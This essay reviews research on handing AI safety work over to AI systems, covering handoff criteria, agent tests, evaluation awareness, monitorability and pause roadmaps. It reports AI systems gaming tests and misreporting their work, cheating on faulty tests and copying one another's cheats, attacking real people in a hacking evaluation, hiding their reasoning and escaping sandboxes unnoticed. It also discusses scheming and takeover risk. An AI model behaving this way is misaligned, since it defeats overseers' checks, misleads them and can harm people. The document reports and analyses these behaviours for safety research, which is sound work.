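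The judge also has to combine the separate answers into an overall one. In a debate about how many primes there are in a range, a false total means that the count for at least one half of the range is false. A safety assessment has no such simple rule. A judge could correctly approve all ten papers in the example and still not know whether the risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory method for combining the answers in such cases.

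They propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to work out. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, an accurate condensed version would contain it too.

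Another proposal is an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them with an AI's help. This would show which deliberate errors get past reviewers. Errors that agents make by accident might be different, and the teams wouldn't have a list of those to check against.

### Epoch AI's tests of research work

Several results from late 2026 show how current models perform on research that has no simple score. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

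The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. These results fit the ranking of alignment tasks fairly well, though Epoch AI's work isn't alignment research.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An ordinary setup mistake led it to the wrong conclusion, and scheming isn't needed to explain the error. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled.

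In another round that Epoch AI published on November 17, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Models had already met that standard on one simpler task, making basic charts. Epoch AI had partly automated that task by October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Finding out whether a conclusion about a model is right takes people much longer than checking a chart, which they can do at a glance.

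Epoch AI also tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Each agent had 3,000 processor-hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the unseen paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved none, but it claimed an improvement in its write-up. It had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. While working, it described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

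Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned these repeated runs, and Sol's left its own out entirely. Both described at length methods that had little effect, and gave little credit to the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but researchers had to check every result. They caught these problems because they could read the agents' full records and compare the results with a known baseline. They can't say how many they would have missed otherwise.

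### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents may make the same mistakes because they share training, and they can also pick up bad habits from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could either fail the test or report that it was faulty.

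Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Other agents could see a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated. Vaid thinks that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that the code also shows them a method that works. Warnings from honest agents were more effective than rejection. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

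Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But the cheating didn't always last. When the same networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

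In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. If agents left such a flaw alone in a research project, their later work would build on it.

Anthropic's AARs share their results and code on a forum, which seemed to improve their scores in August. Vaid's results suggest that sharing may also make their mistakes less independent. A developer could let agents share work while they look for a method, then have agents that haven't seen the forum test it. These agents might still have the same blind spots from training, but they wouldn't have seen a teammate's bad example.

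### Whether human research is any better

Human research has many of the same flaws. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travels through. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to make more undetected errors than people do, but they don't claim to have measured this.

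People working without AI would also have to judge new models, probably with less evidence. Using AI could therefore be justified even if its research contains hidden errors, but only if people recognize how uncertain the combined evidence is. Many polished papers could make that uncertainty harder to recognize.

Carlsmith's more hopeful view of experimental alignment research is compatible with much of the warning. Experiments can show what a model did in a test, but the decision to deploy it also depends on what it will do outside the test.

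One reader of the paper replied that people would notice the poor quality of research done by AI and trust it less, so a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. The main result would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. That seems likely for careful reviewers, but a company that wants to release a model may be less careful.

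Trusting each paper less also doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose a cautious reader of the ten papers treats each as favoring safety by only 1.5 to 1. If the reader still assumes the papers are independent, the estimated risk is about 1.7 percent. Taking the shared assumption into account, the estimate should be about 11 percent.

Another reader, who works on testing robots and other physical systems, thought that people could define more of the problem precisely. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. This would help an alignment team notice that it had never tested a model on, say, a task lasting several days. The method wouldn't show that the list was complete, and it would work badly if the model behaved differently when it knew it was being tested. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the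 task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent.

A third reader hoped that AI would work out a whole theory of alignment from the ground up, a more ambitious project than testing one model after another. Such a theory might replace many weak pieces of evidence with one strong argument. People would then have to judge whether its concepts and assumptions apply to real AI systems, and they might struggle to do so if the theory went far beyond what human researchers could have produced.

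## When to defer to AI: criteria for a handoff

Bowkis and colleagues warn that people could come to rely on AI research whose mistakes they can't see. As AI improves, people may have to rely on it anyway, because they can no longer follow the work and their competitors won't wait. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out what properties an AI would need, and what evidence people would need, before a handoff made sense.

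### Three ways to pass the buck

In 2025, Joshua Clymer argued that human safety researchers need only replace themselves safely with AI agents that can finish the job of aligning superintelligence. He called this passing the buck. The handoff could happen gradually. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do as much as 5,000 people working eight-hour days, far more than the person approving their work could follow.

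Clymer describes three strategies, which call for different evidence:

- **One-time handoff.** An AI does all the remaining work of creating safe superintelligence. People need evidence that it will stay safe through the equivalent of years of research, including while it builds systems far smarter than any they have tested.
- **Iterated handoff.** An AI builds a more capable successor and passes the job on. The evidence can cover a shorter task, but it has to show that the AI can tell whether its successor is only pretending to be safe.
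- **Deference to an AI advisor.** People ask an AI whether they should trust it with one of the other two jobs. They need evidence that it is honest and has good judgment, and they may not know what a good answer should take into account.

Clymer would combine these. People who have worked out what an iterated handoff involves can better question the advisor. They could also have an AI do several years' worth of supervised research on whether to hand over, then spot-check its records to see whether it considered a particular objection or ran a particular experiment. If it always had, further human research would probably add little.

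Clymer asks only that a handoff be safer than keeping people in charge, not that it be proven safe. Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and could collude with a misaligned AI. On this view, people should hand over a task once AI agents are more trustworthy than humans and more capable in every respect that matters for the task.

Capability is easier to establish than trustworthiness. A company can work alongside the agents for months, or leave the safety research of 2024 out of a model's training data and see whether the model makes the same discoveries. Clymer calls the agents trustworthy if they are about as safe as they appear. If they behave well in tests that resemble the real task, and aren't faking, he thinks they will probably behave well in the task too. But no practical test resembles years of unsupervised research, so the agents would have to keep testing one another as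 their work became harder.

Clymer compares the agents to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small nudge. If each change in their work is small enough, the agents can find and repair whatever has gone wrong before the next change. This only works if they don't all go wrong together. If they are copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could change all of them and leave none to object. Cheating spread between neighboring agents in Vaid's experiments, which suggests that the danger is real. As extra protection, Clymer would reward agents for exposing one another's misbehavior and add technical safeguards meant to hold for a while even if the agents were misaligned.

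Yudkowsky asked Clymer what simple principle would let people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones end up with an AI they can justifiably trust to report good ones. Clymer answered with a thought experiment in which an AI that faithfully imitates three months of Yudkowsky's work builds one that can imitate six months, which builds one that can imitate twelve. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. Because each step is small, each imitation would mainly have to check that the next one isn't faking. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could train a successful imitation of him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer granted that the imitation might become dangerous by default, and said that preventing this was the main problem left for people to solve.

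That concession leaves most of the problem unsolved. Another critic asked what a developer should do after catching a model that plans to defect later, since training against the warning sign may only produce a better schemer. One suggestion was to discard the model and train a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all training runs produce a schemer, and a test catches nine in ten schemers with no false alarms. About 9 percent of the models that pass will then be schemers, no matter how many the developer discards. That is much better than training a model to beat the test, but few people would hand over AI research with a 9 percent chance that the model is a schemer.

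### What Greenblatt and Stastny would require

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in February 2026, is mainly about a developer with little time. Greenblatt and Stastny use "full deference" to mean a handoff in which the AI also manages outside dangers, such as rival AI projects. They think this is probably the best option if people can't get more time, but they also think it carries huge risks and would much prefer the extra time.

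Their criteria come down to four properties:

- The AI isn't scheming or seeking power for its own ends.
- It is competent at work that nobody can check, and really tries to do that work well.
- It has sound judgment where feedback is poor or absent, for example about when to build a more capable successor.
- People can still correct it. It follows the orders of a designated group, is honest with that group, and lets the group change its rules or shut it down. It also tries to stop later AI systems from manipulating the group.

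Even an AI that isn't scheming may not use its full ability on a task. For example, it might be able to find the fatal flaw in a safety case but still write the version that reviewers will like.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest a rough standard based on a group of relatively virtuous human safety researchers with the skills of top experts. The AI would have to meet that standard for much longer than any human team has. They imagine thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. Four months at that speed equals nearly 17 years at human speed, and the copies would spend that time mostly reading and responding to one another's work.

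Human experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but Greenblatt and Stastny mostly reject the objection that expert-level judgment is therefore not good enough for a handoff. They think the judgment of either Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan, or Nate Soares would be good enough, although the two disagree about a great deal. Poor choices within that range of views might make the work five times slower, but AI labor would be plentiful enough to pursue several views at once. Human researchers would have the same disagreements, so the objection applies equally to plans in which people do the research. That comparison is fair, but if Soares is right about how hard alignment is, a group with more optimistic views could make an error it can't correct.

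The property most likely to be missing depends on the developer. On the default path, Greenblatt and Stastny expect somewhat more of the risk to come from AI that isn't wise, competent or well-motivated enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, they expect scheming to make up most of the remaining risk. Commercial pressure should help with failures that customers notice quickly, but it won't do much about scheming, because a scheming model looks at least as good as an honest one.

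### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AI that people defer to doesn't have to be perfect if it improves its successors. Greenblatt and Stastny say that an AI is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to improve these qualities in later AI systems without causing a catastrophe along the way. The idea extends Christiano's basin of corrigibility to include wisdom and competence, because an AI could sincerely want to be corrected and still make a disastrous strategic choice.

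Suppose an AI is honest and well-meaning but tends to be overconfident about its own experiments. If it is inside the basin of attraction, it would notice that its predictions keep failing and correct the habit in the next model before moving to more capable systems. If it is outside, it would also be overconfident about its successor and approve a model it should have rejected.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, though they say it's unclear how it works or how easy it is to enter. If it doesn't exist, people could defer to AI on other work but not on making later deference safe. In the meantime, people could make up for criteria the AI doesn't meet. If it lacked only good strategic judgment, for instance, they could keep making the strategic decisions until a later model could take over.

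Staying in the basin takes effort beyond that needed to make AI more capable, and Greenblatt and Stastny call this extra effort a tax. Suppose the next increase in capability takes a company a month of research effort. With a tax of 50 percent, the company needs about two more weeks to keep the new model in the basin. If the tax is ten times the capability effort, which they consider possible, the company needs ten more months, while a rival that skips the safety work reaches the same capability in one month total.

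The tax is therefore a question of lead time. The AI wouldn't need the whole lead at the start, because it could gain more time by negotiating with rivals or sharing safety methods with them. If staying in the basin took three months and the company was one month ahead, the AI would have to gain the other two. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that a handoff might slow AI development, although people usually imagine that it would speed it up. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect the tax to fall eventually, because this kind of work should benefit more from abundant AI thinking, relative to computing power, than capabilities research does.

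After a good start, they think AI would have a pretty high chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This is their most optimistic estimate, which they write as more than 90 percent with a question mark. At 50 times human speed, a month amounts to about four years of work.

The 90 percent estimate assumes that the first AI isn't scheming and is already aligned and capable enough, so it isn't the overall chance that a handoff would succeed. Meeting those conditions is most of what people would have to achieve. If a developer had a 60 percent chance of a good start, the chance of a good start followed by success would be about 54 percent. Greenblatt and Stastny give no calculation behind the 90 percent and say they are very uncertain how anyone would estimate the overall odds. They think people are unlikely ever to be justifiably very confident that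 deference will go well.

### Deferring near the minimum

Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to AI only slightly more capable than it must be to automate safety research and strategy. They expect less capable AI to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power if it turns out to be misaligned. The AI they defer to could then decide, with far more working time than people have, whether to build and trust something smarter.

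They also worry that a company might make the predictable mistake of delaying the handoff while it keeps making its models more capable, because handing work to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful model. The company could end up with AI that is too powerful to control, without having done the work needed to trust it.

A more capable AI would work faster, but this does little to make a handoff safer when time is short if most of that time goes to preparing and testing the AI. Suppose people need six months to prepare and test the AI, which must then do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the AI finishes in one month, for a total of seven. At 500 times human speed, it finishes in a little over a day, for a total of just over six months. The 25-fold increase in speed saves about 14 percent of the total time, and even that saving disappears if people need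 an extra month to check the more capable AI.

The result depends on how much work is left. If ten years of work were left, the slower AI would need six months and the faster one about a week, so the total would fall from twelve months to a little over six. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that a smarter AI might be better if slow self-improvement were the only way to make deference safe enough, but they think this is unlikely. The slower AI could also hand over to a faster one partway through if it concluded that this was safe.

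A harder problem is that an AI "slightly above the minimum" may already be very powerful. Strategy and conceptual research offer little data, so an AI might need to learn from a few examples as well as a top human expert does. An AI with that ability could train on far more experience than any person has, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't sure, and they say the possibility makes deference substantially less attractive.

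Developers could try to reach the minimum needed for a handoff sooner by training AI specifically for forecasting, decisions under uncertainty and messy conceptual research. The aim is for AI to become good enough at safety work before its other capabilities make it much more dangerous.

### Tests for work that nobody can check

Greenblatt and Stastny would judge an AI's research ability and motives mainly by testing its behavior. The tests have to predict how the AI will act on work that people can't grade and where even one failure would be unacceptable.

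Some tests would use another field as a stand-in for alignment. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest string theory, as do Carlsmith and Clymer. The AI would start from an early, confused state of the field, and physicists who know how it later developed would judge the AI's progress. Unpublished research offers a more direct comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have unreleased conceptual work, and testers could see whether the AI reproduces or improves on it.

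In other tests, testers would have the AI work on real safety projects, interview it about difficult judgments, or offer it an easy but forbidden way to get a high score. Forecasting could test effort as well as ability. Testers would take an AI that hadn't been trained to forecast, give it huge resources, and ask for its best possible predictions. If it was really trying, it might train a copy of itself to forecast, check the copy's track record, and combine several methods.

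Testers can also study the effects of weak human supervision. They might train three models whose reviewers spend ten minutes, an hour, and a day, respectively, on each answer. A panel that spends a month on each answer would then grade all three. If the models did about equally well, good behavior would depend little on how closely people had checked the training. If the ten-minute model had learned to fool its reviewers, the one-day model might also be fooling the panel.

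The tests could be long. If the AI was going to work for five months after the handoff, developers could first give it a one-month project, which at 50 times human speed is about four years of human work. They would then only have to assume that good behavior lasts five times as long as they had observed. But people might need years to check a four-year conceptual project. Greenblatt and Stastny consider the difficulty of checking a bigger obstacle than the length of the work, and Bowkis and colleagues found no satisfactory way around it.

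All of this evidence could be worthless if the AI behaves differently in tests than in real use. Greenblatt and Stastny list several ways this could happen. The AI could be scheming and pretend to be aligned. It could notice that it was being tested and behave differently without any plan to deceive. Someone could have tampered with its training data or, after the tests, could feed it an input that turns it against its developers and spreads from copy to copy. Some failures might appear only among very large numbers of agents or after a very long time. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that people deal with these problems separately.

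Developers could also spoil the tests by adjusting the AI until it passed, so they would need held-out tests of a very different kind. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the whole effort to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months for it. A LessWrong reader asked why people couldn't do much of the work in advance, for example by building high-quality evaluation data. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that starting to build such tests now would help.

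### Models that suspect a test

The assumption that AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use is already doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

If a model suspects it is being tested in about 960 of 1,000 tests, only the other 40 or so show how it behaves without that suspicion, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways. The suspicion may not change what the model does, but good behavior in the 960 is consistent both with a model that always behaves well and with one that behaves well only when it thinks someone may be watching.

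Deference should therefore depend on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hasn't said whether it does. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. By Anthropic's definition, a score that high means the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema finds the wording confusing and notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. In peralice's informal tests, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that the task was part of a benchmark.

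Awareness of testing can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. This is sensible because an AI might meet many situations after a handoff that seem too strange to be real. Good behavior deserves much less weight when the model suspects that nothing is real.

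If behavior in tests is unreliable, people need another way to detect scheming. The main one has been to monitor what models do and write as they work. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

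According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

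AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence of their abilities rather than their goals. But Greenblatt and Stastny give behavioral tests little weight until people have ruled out scheming, which is harder with a method that misses more of what a model can hide.

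### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People could give AI the power to harm them long before they let it make their decisions. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust, when an AI could betray people if it chose to, from handing over decisions, when the AI in practice determines the outcome even if a person still signs off. He compares the second to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

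A company would hand over trust but not decisions if it let AI write its security software and design its next model while executives still chose every project. Kokotajlo wants a name for this arrangement because he expects companies to defend risky plans by saying that people still make all the important decisions.

Trusting an AI with access and letting it make decisions also require different evidence. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist being fired, but still reject the candidate because they disagree about how much risk to take. Similarly, an AI could be honest and obedient enough to trust with access to everything, but have slightly different aims from the people it works for. If they let it make all the decisions, the results could gradually move away from what they wanted.

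Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AI could then be in a position to take over while people who no longer understand the problems slow down its attempts to solve them. He isn't confident about this, and his example of the chief executive gives a good reason to delay handing over decisions.

One commenter objected that the line between handing over trust and keeping it is too blurred to be useful. If many different AI systems watch one another and could take over only by all colluding at once, it is unclear whether people have handed over trust. A company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, but nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust in that sense. The commenter feared that people would use a loose definition to call a handoff inevitable, and then use that claim to justify a very risky one. The commenter thought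 it would be clearer to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in a single AI.

Kokotajlo liked the comparison with employees and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He had already described both kinds of handoff as matters of degree. The commenter's questions are probably better for judging a particular plan, since people can measure oversight more easily than they can say when a handoff of trust happened. The distinction between the two kinds of handoff is still useful for rebutting the claim that a plan is safe because a person has the final say.

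It is also unclear when people have handed over decisions. Another commenter pointed out that a president who makes every decision, but bases them all on an AI's briefings, has handed over a good deal. This complicates a suggestion from a reader of Greenblatt and Stastny's post, who thought it safer for people to plan the broad direction of the research and defer to AI mostly on carrying it out. People would have to choose that direction based on results that the AI produced and summarized.

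As a first approximation, Kokotajlo thinks people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AI, though he accepts that the alternatives could be worse. In the comments, one of the Redwood post's writers gave that exception more weight, and thought it could well be right to hand over trust while there was still a serious chance that the AI was scheming. Kokotajlo answered that people shouldn't start treating such a handoff as reasonable just because it will probably happen. The disagreement is partly about what to say in public, but it also matters in practice, because a developer that expects its rivals to be more reckless can use the exception to justify almost any handoff, and its rivals can reason the same way.

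Even a successful handoff could be wasted if people still made the final decisions and ignored the AI's advice. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine a company leader who would rather have a 90 percent chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover, than a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk of takeover. An honest AI with good judgment would tell that leader to slow down. The company could overrule it or train the next model not to raise the subject.

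## The AI 2040 roadmap: pause, then hand over

Greenblatt and Stastny's criteria describe an AI that people could reasonably defer to, but a company also has to decide when to stop making its AI more capable, how long to wait, and when to hand over. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released two very different schedules. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A draft supplement by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen is for a single responsible company that has no such agreement and is only 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors.

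### Ten years by agreement

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the recommendation, called Plan A, is based on the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move those to data centers that both can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as good as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of copies to work on alignment.

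People wouldn't trust those copies at first. They would watch the copies closely, use their early research to make them more trustworthy, and then rely on them for harder work. This bootstrapping would allow years for each step. Around 2040, if researchers are very sure that the AI is aligned, governments would give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders would keep running ordinary policy.

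In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, says a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. Scheming could go unnoticed, and developers might have to stop and redo their training several times. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do so in a few years. If alignment is still unsolved, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely.

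The plan's authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), one author estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken before 2040. Fear of such a collapse is also why they don't recommend a complete shutdown of AI development, which some critics prefer.

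Other critics doubt that China would sign an agreement that left it behind the United States. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, found it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. He also wanted a slower handoff, and Mowshowitz writes that the authors would like one too. A reader argued that nobody could run millions of expert-level AIs for years without losing control of them.

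Plan A also requires companies to publish almost all their research. A METR staff member, writing in Planned Obsolescence, explains that this would help because outside evaluators currently have to justify each question in advance, so they can't easily find risks that nobody thought to ask about. But the writer concedes that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and expects a weaker system based on outside auditors. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion worried that open publication would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to build dangerous AI without a giant data center. An author replied that restricting such discussion would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases.

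Openness doesn't guarantee good judgment. In several of the AI Futures Project's failure scenarios, monitoring works but officials still approve flawed safety cases. Ten years would give people more time to look for the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, but they would still have to recognize those errors.

### A few months at one company

The plan's letter comes from Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which ranked strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A allows about ten years for safety work, and Plan B allows one to three. Plan C allows only as long as the leading company's lead lasts, which Greenblatt then put at two to nine months. The draft roadmap is for Plan C.

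Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap "a very rough draft" and ask readers to treat it as "internal research notes". They warn that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover." They recommend it as a way to use limited time and money, and expect companies to do something much less reasonable.

The roadmap has four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. AI is still too weak to pose a major threat to humanity by itself or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI more than triples the speed of AI research labor, or can do nearly all of what a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025.
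2. Mitigation and elicitation starts at that threshold. Scheming is now a serious concern, so the company tests its safeguards and studies deliberately misaligned models. It also tries to get good safety research out of its AI (elicitation), and uses AI labor to gain more time, for example by improving ways to verify international agreements.
3. The pause starts, by default, at the minimum capability for handoff. The company stops increasing its AI's general abilities and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and good at safety work.
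4. After handoff, the AI manages the development of its successors. It has to keep them aligned while staying ahead of competitors or getting them to slow down. It might share a cheap alignment method with them, or seek regulation that binds everyone.

The minimum capability for handoff is the level at which an AI could take over the work if it were sufficiently aligned, perhaps after some narrow extra training. The AI must at least be able to automate AI research and the continuing technical safety work. An AI can reach this level and still be scheming, so reaching it is a reason to pause rather than hand over.

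### A six-month lead

Suppose a company passes the threefold threshold with a six-month lead. It keeps developing AI at full speed, and its nearest competitor stays six months behind. When its AI reaches the minimum for handoff, AI research labor is 15 times as fast as it would be without AI. The company then pauses for four and a half months, leaving six weeks of its lead for the AI to use after the handoff.

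Because safety research is harder to speed up than AI research in general, one of the draft's estimates raises the general speedup to the power of 0.6:

15^0.6 ≈ 5.1 and 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9

The four-and-a-half-month pause would then produce about 23 months' worth of safety research, compared with less than nine months' worth at the threefold threshold.

This is the main reason to pause late. Greenblatt and Larsen don't want to continue past the minimum because they expect that a smarter AI would have to wait while people worked out whether its research was right, and that it would be more likely to scheme. The argument works only if getting to the minimum is fairly safe. The draft accepts some extra risk on the way there in exchange for more time to prepare the handoff.

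### Stopping earlier or continuing further

The company should stop earlier if its safeguards won't work on AI at the minimum for handoff. It can also stop earlier if its lead is large enough for a second pause later. Poor security can be another reason to stop earlier. If foreign competitors advance mainly by stealing the company's models and methods, the company loses little of its lead by slowing down, because they slow down too.

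Continuing past the minimum makes sense if the safeguards still work and safety research is held back by the AI's ability rather than by people's understanding. It could also make sense if the company had strong evidence that a more capable AI wouldn't scheme. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect either condition to hold. A safety team that can't persuade its company to stop may have to do the work later, with whatever AI the company has built by then.

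### Alternatives to a handoff

If alignment looks too hard, the company could stop and let its competitors overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety, offer its competitors whatever it learned, and show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to give up its lead. One objection is that competitors might not use its methods, but the draft warns that this objection could be self-serving. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to stop, though they think people may later see stopping as obviously the right choice.

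Another option is to enhance people. The most promising version is whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated people could think as fast as AI, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgment on questions that are hard to check. The draft gives a very low-confidence estimate that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after fairly powerful AI became available. That makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

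Some critics of Plan A would use a much longer delay to raise human intelligence biologically. One of the plan's authors replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that a population-wide increase was very unlikely even in 60 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

### Thresholds, leaders and leads

A company may not know when it has reached either threshold. Anthropic's staff guessed a fourfold gain, which would put the company past the first threshold, but such guesses are weak evidence. METR's twofold estimate is for the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

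The handoff threshold is harder to measure. Larsen's 80 percent confidence interval for the speedup of AI research at that point ranges from 5 to 100 times. By the same formula, a pause of four and a half months could equal anywhere from one to nearly six years of safety research, and the upper figure is probably too high because the draft expects safety work to fall further behind as AI improves. The company also has to judge whether its AI could do conceptual research that people struggle to check. An AI that deliberately underperformed could make the company think it hadn't reached the threshold.

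The roadmap assumes leaders who would make great sacrifices to slow down for several months. Yet Greenblatt and Larsen also plan for a company that repeatedly catches its models misbehaving and keeps using them because governments won't coordinate a slowdown. Even Amodei, who has called for a slowdown, rejects a pause.

A company would find it easier to stop if it expected its competitor to follow. Import AI (2026) describes a game-theory paper in which faster news about who has stopped has two opposite effects. A company gains more by stopping first, because its competitor can respond sooner, but it also loses less by waiting to see whether its competitor stops. When companies trust each other only moderately, more transparency can leave neither willing to go first. This is also a problem for Plan A, which relies heavily on transparency.

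The lead might also disappear during the pause. The competitor in the example could catch up sooner if its own AI speeds up its research or if it steals the leader's model. If it needs only four months, it catches up two weeks before the pause ends. The leader then has to hand over to an AI it hasn't finished testing or fall behind. Training a more capable AI to finish the work sooner would use up more of the lead. Companies keep their strongest models private, so the leader can only guess how long it has.

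### The argument over an earlier handoff

Reducing the risks of AI involves many questions that nobody can test, so Anthropic suggests selectively improving models' conceptual reasoning. In September 2026, people on LessWrong debated whether this would also allow a safer, earlier handoff.

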